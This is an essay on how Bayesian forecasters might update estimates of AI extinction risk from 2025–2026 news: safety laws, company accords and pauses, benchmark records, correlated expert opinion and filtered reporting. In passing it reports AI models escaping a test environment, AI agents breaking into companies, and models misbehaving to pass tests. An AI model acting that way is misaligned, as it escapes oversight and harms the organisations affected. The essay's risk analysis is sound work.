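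How much this matters depends on how the reader expects humanity to survive. Suppose a summer like that of 2026 had a 60% chance of happening if extinction is coming, a 50% chance if people keep control of AI without needing a scare, and a 75% chance if a scare is what saves them. If she gives survival without a scare a weight of 80% and survival through a scare 20%, the likelihood ratio for extinction over survival is 1.09. With weights of 60% and 40% it is 1, and with 20% and 80% it is 0.86. These numbers are made up, but forecasters do disagree about whether such an incident should raise or lower their estimates of the risk.

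### A range on both sides of 1

For someone who already expected any serious trouble to come late, the safety results and incidents of 2025 and 2026 together might have a likelihood ratio of between 0.7 and 1.5 for extinction by 2100. Both limits are judgments. Going below 0.7 would require evidence about models that people can no longer check, and little exists. A ratio above 1.5 would need signs that models pursue aims of their own, but most of the misbehaviour companies have reported was aimed at finishing a task or passing a test. Someone who expected AI to be ruthless by now has reason to choose a lower ratio, while someone who counted on being able to read models' thoughts has reason to stay near 1.5.

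On that range the newspaper reader's 5% becomes something between 3.6% and 7.3%.

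## What laws and policy say about the risk

Governments and companies responded to the incidents of 2026 with promises, pauses and new rules. Legislators mostly act once a danger has become visible, so a law that protects people may also be a sign that they are in more danger than they realised.

### The effect of a law and the news that it passed

Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be high or low. Legislators notice some of the danger, so a safety law has an 80% chance of passing if the danger is high and a 40% chance if it is low. Without the law, AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100 if the danger is high and a 2% chance if it is low. The law cuts the risk by 30% in either case, to 7% if the danger is high and 1.4% if it is low. All these numbers are illustrative.

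Before the vote, the risk is 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 10% = 7.6% if the danger is high and, by the same calculation, about 1.8% if it is low. The average is 4.7%. When the law passes, the probability that the danger is high rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the estimate becomes

2/3 × 7% + 1/3 × 1.4% = 5.1%

The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so a sensible observer becomes slightly more worried when the law passes, even though the law reduces the risk. Her estimate would have fallen to 4% if legislators had voted the law down. The law would have to cut the risk by more than about 45% for its passage to reassure her.

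The law is still worth having because, given what the observer now believes about the danger, it lowers the risk from 7.3% to 5.1%. Similarly, a patient prescribed a powerful drug has reason both to worry more about her illness and to take the drug.

Someone who already knew that the danger was high learns nothing about it from the vote, though the law's passage still lowers her estimate from 7.6% to 7%, a ratio of 0.92. People who follow AI closely are often in nearly the same position, because legislators read about the same break-ins as everyone else. They learn something about the danger from a new law only if the people who wrote it knew more than the public, for example from confidential tests.

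It also matters why a law passed. If this one had a 60% chance of passing whether the danger was high or low, its passage would lower the estimate from 4.9% to 4.2%. The United States may soon pass AI laws for reasons that have little to do with the danger. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. Some of those voters were probably thinking about data centres near their homes. A spying scandal around the chipmaker Nvidia also strengthened a push in Congress for tighter controls on chip exports. Rules passed for such reasons are weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, so a forecaster can lower the estimate to reflect whatever protection they give. That may not be much, since the superforecasters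 in the conditional trees study expected to learn almost nothing from compute restrictions.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to thinking of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do. This is compatible with Bayes' rule. A forecaster's 5% estimate of the risk is already an average over the choices people might make, and news about those choices changes how much weight each one gets.

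### How much a signal costs

Policy news is also evidence about whether people will hold AI back when that requires sacrifice. Writing an essay in favour of caution requires little sacrifice, so someone who would never give up revenue for safety might write one too. An action is stronger evidence when it requires more sacrifice and is harder to reverse.

For illustration, suppose that effective restraint has a 30% chance if AI is going to cause extinction by 2100 and a 60% chance if it is not. Knowing for certain that people will restrain AI effectively would then give a likelihood ratio of 0.5 for extinction. The table shows how much weaker the evidence from the usual signals is. It excludes any evidence they provide about how high the danger is.

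| Signal | Chance if restraint will hold | Chance if it will not | Ratio for extinction | A 5% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | 95% | 85% | 0.97 | 4.8% |
| Voluntary accord | 80% | 65% | 0.94 | 4.7% |
| Costly company policy | 50% | 30% | 0.86 | 4.3% |
| Statute with penalties | 50% | 25% | 0.81 | 4.1% |
| Enforcement against a leading company | 40% | 10% | 0.68 | 3.4% |

### Statements and accords

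In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower AI development. Amodei heads an AI company, so he had some commercial reason not to write this, but the essay alone did not oblige him to slow development. Public statements also conflict. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which his administration calls super intelligence, or SI.

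In the same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that one says "SI" and the other "AI". Neither text, as quoted, limits what anyone may build. In November, according to the American treasury secretary, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this, so either side could later deny or reinterpret it. The channel could still be valuable in a crisis, but agreeing to set one up takes little more commitment than making a speech.

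In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord imposes no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance, and does not specify what an auditor must test.

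The companies have since added deadlines to the accord, which makes their promise easier to check. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have the board committees meet by that January date. Hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size, so meeting the deadline would be only slightly reassuring. Missing it would be much stronger evidence in the other direction, because a company that intended to restrain itself would be very unlikely to miss such an easy deadline.

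### Company policies and pauses

A company can withdraw its own policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is evidence that companies abandon restraint under competition, when it would matter most, so a careful reader would now give less weight to similar pledges from other companies.

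Yet both leading companies have since paused some of their work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes OpenAI's pause in August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, for 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Both pauses followed embarrassing incidents, so even a company that cared only about its reputation and liability might have paused. They show that OpenAI can stop training when something goes wrong, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would do so without an incident.

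Anthropic's delay is more informative in this respect. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models and is moving technical staff to safety work.

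It is hard to tell how much the delay cost Anthropic. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. If investors reward a delay, a company with no interest in safety also has a motive to announce one, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

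The same post's author complains that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining begins, but still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk makes the delay more credible, but anyone who had read the prospectus learned little on 30 November.

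Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this absurdly short. He supposes that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of models, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days from every frontier company, which on the same assumption would add a year to a year and a half. Anthropic's 14-day wait is better evidence that the company is willing to try waiting periods than that they will protect anyone.

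### Statutes and enforcement

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), are that companies with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois SB 315 has similar requirements from the same date and adds independent audits, which begin in 2028 according to *United States*, Tam's lawyer's overview of the new rules.

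These laws are harder to reverse than a company policy, but the penalties for breaking them are small. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the act covers. A state spokesperson declined to say how New York would act against companies that fail to register.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can have a dangerous model restricted or withdrawn from the market, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. So far it has mostly asked questions. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details of their safety incidents and of what they had changed since. Campaigners and researchers have urged European leaders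 to go further if necessary, and to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about themselves. A forecaster should lower their estimate of the risk somewhat because the Commission has these powers, and lower it further if the Commission uses them against a company that resists.

In July the EU also postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These rules mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, so the delay has almost no direct effect on the risk of extinction. But it is slight evidence that the EU relaxes its rules when they become inconvenient.

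### If a government blocks a release

In the survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50% chance by 2030. The median expert gave it a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

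Two events that nearly counted followed almost immediately. On 12 June the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers, but *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes the government's action as a request, not an order. Governments are evidently willing to interfere with releases, so someone answering the question today might well give a higher figure.

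Because a restriction has a 50% chance of happening, its happening can raise the newspaper reader's estimate from 5% to at most 10%. In a more realistic case, based again on the safety law example, a restriction has a 70% chance if the danger is high and a 30% chance if it is low, and governments willing to restrict one model will cut the total risk by 30%. The estimate starts at 4.9%, then rises to 5.3% if a restriction happens by 2030 or falls to 4.4% if none does.

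A restriction might not be good news under either of the forecasters' main theories. Those who expected one early thought that AI had already become dangerous enough to need it, citing Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. If they are right, a restriction is a symptom of danger. Those who expected one late thought that governments would not need to act as long as companies restrained themselves, so a restriction may be a sign that voluntary restraint has failed. A restriction on an otherwise unremarkable model, under a routine licensing system, would be much more reassuring than an emergency order.

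### What became of earlier agreements

International agreements also followed alarms about dangers before AI. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. The table lists what followed some early agreements on weapons and ozone.

| Agreement | What followed | Did the risk fall? |
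|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Most nuclear tests moved underground | Yes for fallout, not for war |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nine countries have nuclear weapons today; Kennedy had feared 15 to 25 in the 1970s | Probably |
| SALT I, 1972 | The world's stock of warheads grew from over 40,000 to about 70,000 by 1986 | Not at first |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme | No |
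| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Countries phased out nearly all the harmful chemicals, and the ozone layer is recovering | Yes |

Early momentum was followed by lower risk in perhaps half of these cases. That is a rough count of a few famous agreements, and a different selection could change it. The outcomes also don't prove that the agreements lowered the risk, because fewer countries might have built nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared even without a treaty.

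Controlling AI is more like controlling arms than like phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. A few companies made most of those chemicals, and they could develop and sell substitutes. Scientists could also measure the ozone layer to see whether the protocol was working. AI companies and governments, by contrast, are competing for military and commercial advantage, and there is no agreed measure of how close the world is to losing control of AI.

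If early agreements halve a risk half the time and otherwise do nothing, they cut it by 25% on average. That is close to the 30% cut in the safety law example, and well short of the 45% cut at which the law's passage would have reassured the observer.

### Could regulation make things worse?

Some people expect AI regulation to do nothing, or even to raise the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI development would probably increase it. A common argument is that rules slow careful developers and let others catch up. Amodei opposes a complete stop partly for this reason. He estimates that American companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of that size.

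A weak law can also displace a stronger one. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model carried a foreseeable risk of soon causing over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would override some state laws on AI. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei has since written that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. A forecaster who sees the headline "Congress passes AI safety law" needs to check which state laws the new law overrides.

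A law may also have no effect if it doesn't clearly define what it bans. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers proposals to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process of building AI. Lorica, who says his own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is on the low side, is not sure what such a ban would prohibit without a clear definition. He asks whether a company would break it by letting a coding agent improve its training software.

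These doubts make it worse news when a law passes, because a law that fails to reduce the risk can still be evidence that the risk is high. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the law in the first example cuts the risk by 30%, a 35% chance that it does nothing and a 15% chance that it raises the risk by 20%. The average cut is then 12%. The observer's estimate rises from 5.5% to 6.5% when the law passes, a ratio of 1.19 instead of 1.1.

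The argument about rivals is much weaker against laws that require companies to publish information and report incidents, because these laws hardly slow companies down. They may also help people notice danger in time, and they make a year without reported incidents better evidence of safety, provided that a regulator checks that companies comply. A first law that requires almost nothing can still lead to a better one. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required no cuts in any chemical, but countries later negotiated the Montreal Protocol within its framework.

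### A range for policy news

The laws, accords and pauses of 2025 and 2026 together might have a likelihood ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 for extinction by 2100, though both limits are illustrative judgments. The costly delays and new statutes favour a ratio below 1, but Anthropic's abandoned pledge and the accord's lack of penalties partly offset them. A ratio much below 0.8 would require evidence that a regulator had stopped a leading company from doing something profitable and had not soon relented. The American directive of June came closest, but AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that within two weeks the administration had approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model.

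Likelihood ratios above 1 apply to people who learned from the laws that AI was dangerous. The newspaper reader, starting from 5%, would end up between 4% and 5.9%. If she has already updated on the break-ins themselves, she should stay in the lower half of that range.

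## How to combine many weak signals

Someone who follows AI news for a year sees dozens of weak signals. Thirty signals with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would multiply the odds of a catastrophe by about 17 if they were independent of one another, conditional on whether the catastrophe will happen. News about AI mostly does not meet this condition.

### When to multiply ratios

If the hypothesis is true, the probability of seeing two pieces of evidence is

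P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁, H)

The same equation holds with not-H in place of H. Dividing one equation by the other shows that the combined ratio always equals the ratio for E₁ times the ratio that E₂ has once E₁ is known. A forecaster can use the ordinary ratio for E₂ only if E₁ does not change the probability of E₂, whether she assumes that H is true or that it is false. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

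Conditionally independent signals can still occur together more often than they would by chance. In a hospital, fever and rash occur together this way because some patients have a disease that causes both. A doctor can still multiply the two likelihood ratios if fever doesn't make a rash more likely either among patients with the disease or among those without it.

With AI the condition usually fails, because "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" each cover several very different futures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a small example. One model gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each 2/3, and both treat the events as independent. Someone who weights the models equally gives each event a probability of 1/2, but she gives the pair 5/18, which is more than the 1/4 she would give if she considered them independent. If the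 first event happens, she trusts the second model more and so considers the second event more likely.

### Ten records in a year

The forecaster who accepted the expert panel's figures is in the same position, because she is averaging over slow and rapid progress. She gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and puts the risk of a mass-death catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, or 4% overall. If a benchmark record has a 90% chance of being broken under rapid progress and a 60% chance under slow progress, breaking it has a likelihood ratio of about 1.175 for the catastrophe. The table compares what she gets by multiplying that ratio with what she gets by first updating her probability of rapid progress. The 25%, 90% and 60% are illustrative assumptions.

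| Records | Risk if she multiplies the ratios | Probability of rapid progress | Correct risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 25% | 4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 33% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 8.5% | 72% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 17% | 95% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 51% | 99.9% | 10.0% |

Multiplying the ratios works well for the first few records but then gives badly wrong results. By the time the tenth record is broken, she is already 93% sure that progress is rapid, so she learns little from it, and its ratio for the catastrophe is only 1.02. No number of such records can raise her probability of the catastrophe above 10%, which is the probability she gives it if progress is rapid.

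Even 9.6% may be too high, because it assumes that the records are independent of each other once she knows the pace of progress. Suppose instead that one new model broke all ten records, and that none would have been broken without it. Then she has seen only one event. If such a model had a 90% chance of appearing under rapid progress and a 60% chance under slow progress, her estimate should be 4.7%.

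This is a realistic worry. Google claimed the best score on 19 benchmarks when it released Gemini 3, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. A single dimension of general capability accounts for about half the variance in the scores that Epoch AI studied. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a stronger common factor, which explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks.

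Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* puts the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks at 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. These figures probably overstate the overlap between two records in the same year, because the data cover models from several years and a much later model beats an earlier one at nearly everything.

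The overlap may also be shrinking. Across four benchmarks, the common factor explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 on. By then, companies had begun to train models specifically for reasoning. The second figure comes from only four models, so Krakauer treats it as provisional.

Epoch AI's post suggests two explanations for the common factor. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or companies may be paying for separate work on each ability because customers want them all. The records share a cause either way, but in the second case that cause is largely company spending. A forecaster who believes the second explanation should treat ten records as weaker evidence about abilities that nobody has trained or tested.

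### Grouping signals by cause

The simplest remedy is to sort the year's signals into groups before assigning any of them a number. To test whether two signals belong together, the forecaster supposes that she already knows how fast AI is progressing, or whether safety methods will work on stronger models. If learning of one signal would still make her think the other more likely, they belong in the same group. For example, ten records from one model launch form one group, and a leaked memo and the five articles about it form another.

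Then she gives each group a single ratio by asking how probable the whole group was in each kind of world. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index already combines 41 benchmarks, so she can ask how probable the year's rise in the index was under rapid and slow progress, and ignore the separate records. She should also include records that were expected to be broken but were not.

Finally, the forecaster multiplies the likelihood ratios of the groups. This is safe if the groups bear on the catastrophe through separate causes, which a Bayesian network can help her check. The network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus tables that give the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, a paper on legal evidence, recommends such networks when several dependent pieces of evidence bear on several hypotheses.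 The forecaster fills in the tables, and software calculates the combined ratio.

A network small enough to calculate by hand has two causes, the pace of AI progress and whether today's safety methods fail in much stronger models, with an arrow from each to the catastrophe. This example assumes that the methods have a 50% chance of failing at either pace. The risks of a mass-death catastrophe by 2100 in the table below are illustrative, chosen so that the rows average to the panel's 2% and 10%.

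| Pace of progress | Methods hold | Methods fail |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Rapid | 2% | 18% |

She now sees a group of records that is twice as probable under rapid progress, and a safety result that is 1.5 times as probable if the methods fail. Her probability of rapid progress rises from 25% to 40%, and her probability of failure from 50% to 60%. Weighting the four cells by the new probabilities gives a risk of 6.0%. The shortcut of multiplying the two groups' ratios for the catastrophe, 1.32 and 1.17, also takes her from 4% to 6.0%.

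The shortcut becomes less accurate if she adds an arrow from the pace of progress to the safety result. Suppose the result is that models' written reasoning becomes harder to monitor, and that fast progress makes this more likely whether or not the methods fail. If progress is fast, she might put the probability of this result at 90% if the methods fail and 80% if they hold. If progress is slow, she might put it at 70% if they fail and 40% if they hold. The network then gives 6.5% and multiplication gives 6.7%.

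An overlap between two weak signals therefore does little harm, and an error of 0.2 points is too small to justify drawing a diagram. The large errors come from counting the same cause ten or twenty times. For cases in between, *Evidence Evaluation* (Renooij, 2016) studies how far the combined ratio can change when people ignore a dependence.

### Experts who read the same news

Experts change their estimates because of the same events that a newspaper reader hears about. Suppose she starts at 5% for extinction by 2100 and reads about a safety result with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises her estimate to 7.3%. She then reads that the result has alarmed several experts. If she multiplies her odds by 1.5 again, she counts the same result twice and arrives at 10.6%.

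Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* describes a causal chain in which true claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts come to believe the claims by hearing those arguments. Someone who knows only what an expert believes can infer that some argument exists, but someone who already knows all the arguments has very little left to learn from the expert's belief. One commenter objected that knowing the expert's opinion could equally make the arguments redundant. That is roughly true when the expert has weighed everything the reader knows and the reader can't judge it herself.

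How far a forecaster should defer to an expert depends on which of them has seen or understood more. METR's staff saw data at Anthropic that the company later redacted, so their conclusions contain information that a reader of the published report can't get elsewhere. To avoid counting the public evidence twice, the forecaster can first predict how much that evidence alone would change the expert's odds. If she expected the odds to rise by a factor of 1.5 and they rose by a factor of 2, the extra factor of 1.33 is new to her. She should shrink it towards 1 if she doubts the expert's judgment.

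Two experts may also rely on some of the same evidence, a problem that Robert Clemen studied in *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987). Suppose both read a report with a likelihood ratio of 2. One also has private evidence with a ratio of 1.5, and the other has separate private evidence with a ratio of 1.25. Their odds rise by factors of 3 and 2.5. Multiplying these gives 7.5, which counts the report twice. Dividing by 2 to count it once gives 3.75.

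Nobody can list everything that a large group of experts has in common, but a rough correction is possible. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. If n sources are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, they are worth

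n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth slightly less than two. A larger survey of AI researchers gives a better estimate of what researchers think. It hardly improves an estimate of the risk if most of them share the same mistaken assumptions.

### News that nobody prints

Newspapers report when an AI agent breaks into a company, but not when a month passes without a break-in. A reader who updates on each story will therefore become steadily more worried, even if every story is true.

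*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a hypothetical salesman with a box that may contain a diamond. He may say only true things but can withhold facts, so he points out every sign of a diamond and omits the rest. The buyer has to consider both the facts and why the salesman chose them.

*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a follow-up to that essay, uses a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, though nobody knows which side. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 were heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, but the value of the report depends on how the speaker chose what to say:

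| How the speaker chose | Ratio for a coin that favours heads |
|---|---|
| Picked three flips in advance and reported them | 8 |
| Wanted to report three heads, and could have done so whenever there were at least three | 1.4 |
| Reports every head and no tails | 1/16 |

In the last case the other seven flips must have been tails, so a report that mentions only heads is good evidence that the coin favours tails.

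The same arithmetic applies to a year of AI incidents. Suppose that a serious incident happens in 30% of months if current models are reckless and in 15% of months if they are not, that the months are independent, and that all incidents become public. The reader hears of incidents in three months of the year. Those three months alone have a likelihood ratio of 8 for recklessness. The nine quiet months have a combined ratio of 0.17, so the ratio for the whole year is 1.4. The ratio for extinction is even closer to 1.

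The chance that an incident becomes public can also change from year to year. If journalists covered a third of all incidents in 2024 and every one in 2026, the number of stories would triple without any change in the models. If an outlet wants one alarming AI story a day and can always find one, the existence of today's story has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she can update only on its content.

When a source selects evidence to alarm people, a weak item can reasonably reassure them. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes this point about arguments. Suppose a campaign group always publicises the worst incident of the year, and that incident has a 70% chance of being serious if models are reckless and a 30% chance if they are not. If the group leads with something trivial, the likelihood ratio for recklessness is 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, which is evidence against recklessness.

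### Time without a catastrophe

If AI is never going to cause a catastrophe, humanity is certain to get through this year without one. If AI is going to cause one by 2100, the chance of getting through this year is the share of the risk that lies after it. The likelihood ratio for a period without a catastrophe is therefore simple:

likelihood ratio = share of the risk that is still to come

A reader who puts extinction at 5% and spreads the risk evenly over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 should lower her estimate to 4.94% after one year without extinction. If she thought half of the risk fell between 2027 and 2031, she should lower it to 2.6% on reaching 2032. If she thought AI could not kill everyone before 2040, surviving until then would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her estimate. People who expect an early catastrophe should therefore lower their estimates the most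 if it doesn't happen when they expected.

Forecasters who are unsure of the yearly risk can use survival to compare possible rates. At a constant rate μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt), so t years of survival have a likelihood ratio of e^(−(μ₁ − μ₂)t) for the higher rate μ₁ over the lower rate μ₂. If a forecaster thinks yearly risks of 1% and 0.05% are equally likely, ten years without a catastrophe give a likelihood ratio of 0.91, and her confidence in the higher rate falls only from 50% to 48%.

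*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, repeats the objection that nobody could have observed anything except survival. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas answers it with a thought experiment about supervolcanoes. Jack lives on Earth, where eruptions could have ended life before he was born. Jill lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. She reasonably concludes from Earth's long record of survival that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack can draw the same conclusion, because he has the same record and the only extra thing he knows is that he is Jack, which is irrelevant to how often fatal eruptions happen.

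Thomas also explains why near misses can seem to understate a danger. Suppose an eruption has a 50% chance in each period, and life survives one eruption in ten. Survivors would find eruptions in about one past period in eleven, a rate 5.5 times too low. But if the true rate were 50%, life would have had only a 0.25% chance of lasting ten periods, so long survival is evidence against that rate. The two effects cancel, and the observed rate is a good estimate if the record is long. AI's record is only a few years long, so we can learn little from it even by taking it at face value.

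### A ledger for existential catastrophe

With these precautions, one calculation can combine the ranges for AI progress, safety research and policy to update the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The ratios are illustrative judgments about other outcomes, so using them here is an approximation.

| Group of evidence, 2025–2026 | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio | Outcome it was set for |
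|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress | 1 | 1.7 | Mass-death catastrophe |
| Safety research and incidents | 0.7 | 1.5 | Extinction |
| Laws and policy | 0.8 | 1.2 | Extinction |
| Product | 0.56 | 3.06 | |

The approximation is rough. For example, evidence about an AI takeover has a ratio further from 1 for existential catastrophe than for extinction. The range for AI progress also assumes a 10% risk if progress is rapid, which is inconsistent with a prior of 25%. The three priors below are illustrative, and each must predate the evidence.

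| Prior | After the lowest product | After the highest product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.31% |
| 5% | 2.9% | 13.9% |
| 25% | 15.7% | 50.5% |

The results range from 0.06% to 50.5%. Measured in Good's decibans, the contributions of the prior and the evidence add up to the total spread. The lowest and highest priors are 25.2 decibans apart, and the lowest and highest products are 7.4 apart, so about 77% of the spread comes from the prior and 23% from the evidence.

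These shares depend on who is being compared. Priors of 5% and 25% are only 8 decibans apart, so for people within that range, disagreement about two years of evidence can matter almost as much as disagreement about the prior. It matters much less for the two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, who ended with medians of 0.12% and 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. If the sceptics applied the highest product to their estimate and the worried group applied the lowest, their estimates would be 0.37% and 12.3%, still more than thirtyfold apart.

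The highest product double counts some evidence, because the laws and pauses of 2026 were partly reactions to break-ins that the safety row already includes. For a reader who knew about the break-ins, setting the upper limit for policy to 1 lowers the highest product to 2.55, which raises a prior of 5% to at most 11.8%.

The three ratios are also unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If their errors are unrelated, and she combines the widths of the ranges in decibans using the standard rule for independent errors, the product lies between about 0.8 and 2.2, and her 5% becomes between 4% and 10%. But errors of judgment tend to be correlated. Somebody who is too easily alarmed will probably set all three ratios too high, so the full range is the better guide to how far two people might differ.

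If someone spreads the risk evenly from 2025 to 2100, two years without a catastrophe would add a row with a ratio of about 0.97, which would not visibly change the totals.

### Ranges instead of a single prior

Some philosophers would object to starting each row of the ledger from a single number, because nobody has evidence that supports 5% over 4% or 7%. They prefer imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's belief as a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold precise opinions and update them by Bayes' rule. The person believes only what all the members agree on. Someone whose committee has priors from 0.1% to 25% would report the ledger's full range, 0.06% to 50.5%, as her current belief.

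Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a made-up average, and it lets other people see how much depends on the prior. The main objection is that a wide range may never narrow. If the range includes every prior from 0% to 100%, it will still run from 0% to 100% after any evidence that is possible on both hypotheses, because for each final probability there is some prior that leads to it. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

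Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* illustrates the problem with a coin of unknown bias. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, almost anyone would say the next flip has about a 50% chance of heads. A committee with every possible opinion about the coin still ranges from 0% to 100%, because some members were so sure of a strong bias beforehand that 1,000 flips have barely moved them. Vallinder proves that excluding extreme starting estimates doesn't solve the problem. For example, if the committee starts with every estimate between 10% and 90%, and there is no limit on how stubborn members can be, the final range will still include everything between 10% and 90%.

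The philosopher James Joyce accepts this result for the coin because he thinks a person who knows nothing about its bias also doesn't know how to learn from its flips. Vallinder replies that the same problem would affect nearly every belief, because without evidence we can rule out almost no opinions. Excluding some committee members would avoid the problem, but it requires a reason that doesn't come from the evidence, and the committee was meant to make such reasons unnecessary.

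One remedy is to limit how much weight each member's first opinion gets. If it counts for no more than two flips, the range after 1,000 flips with 500 heads is 49.9% to 50.1%. Another is to remove members that gave very low probabilities to what then happened. The philosopher Seamus Bradley argues that, despite inertia, some imprecise probabilities do better than precise ones on a list of standards that includes learning from evidence.

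Forecasts of extinction have a milder form of the problem. The odds at 25% are 333 times the odds at 0.1%, and if every member applies the same likelihood ratio, they will remain 333 times as high after any amount of evidence. The members can still reach practical agreement, but only if the evidence is strong. A combined ratio of 1/1,000 would bring every forecast below 0.04%. With the ratios in the ledger, the members will still disagree about as much as before.

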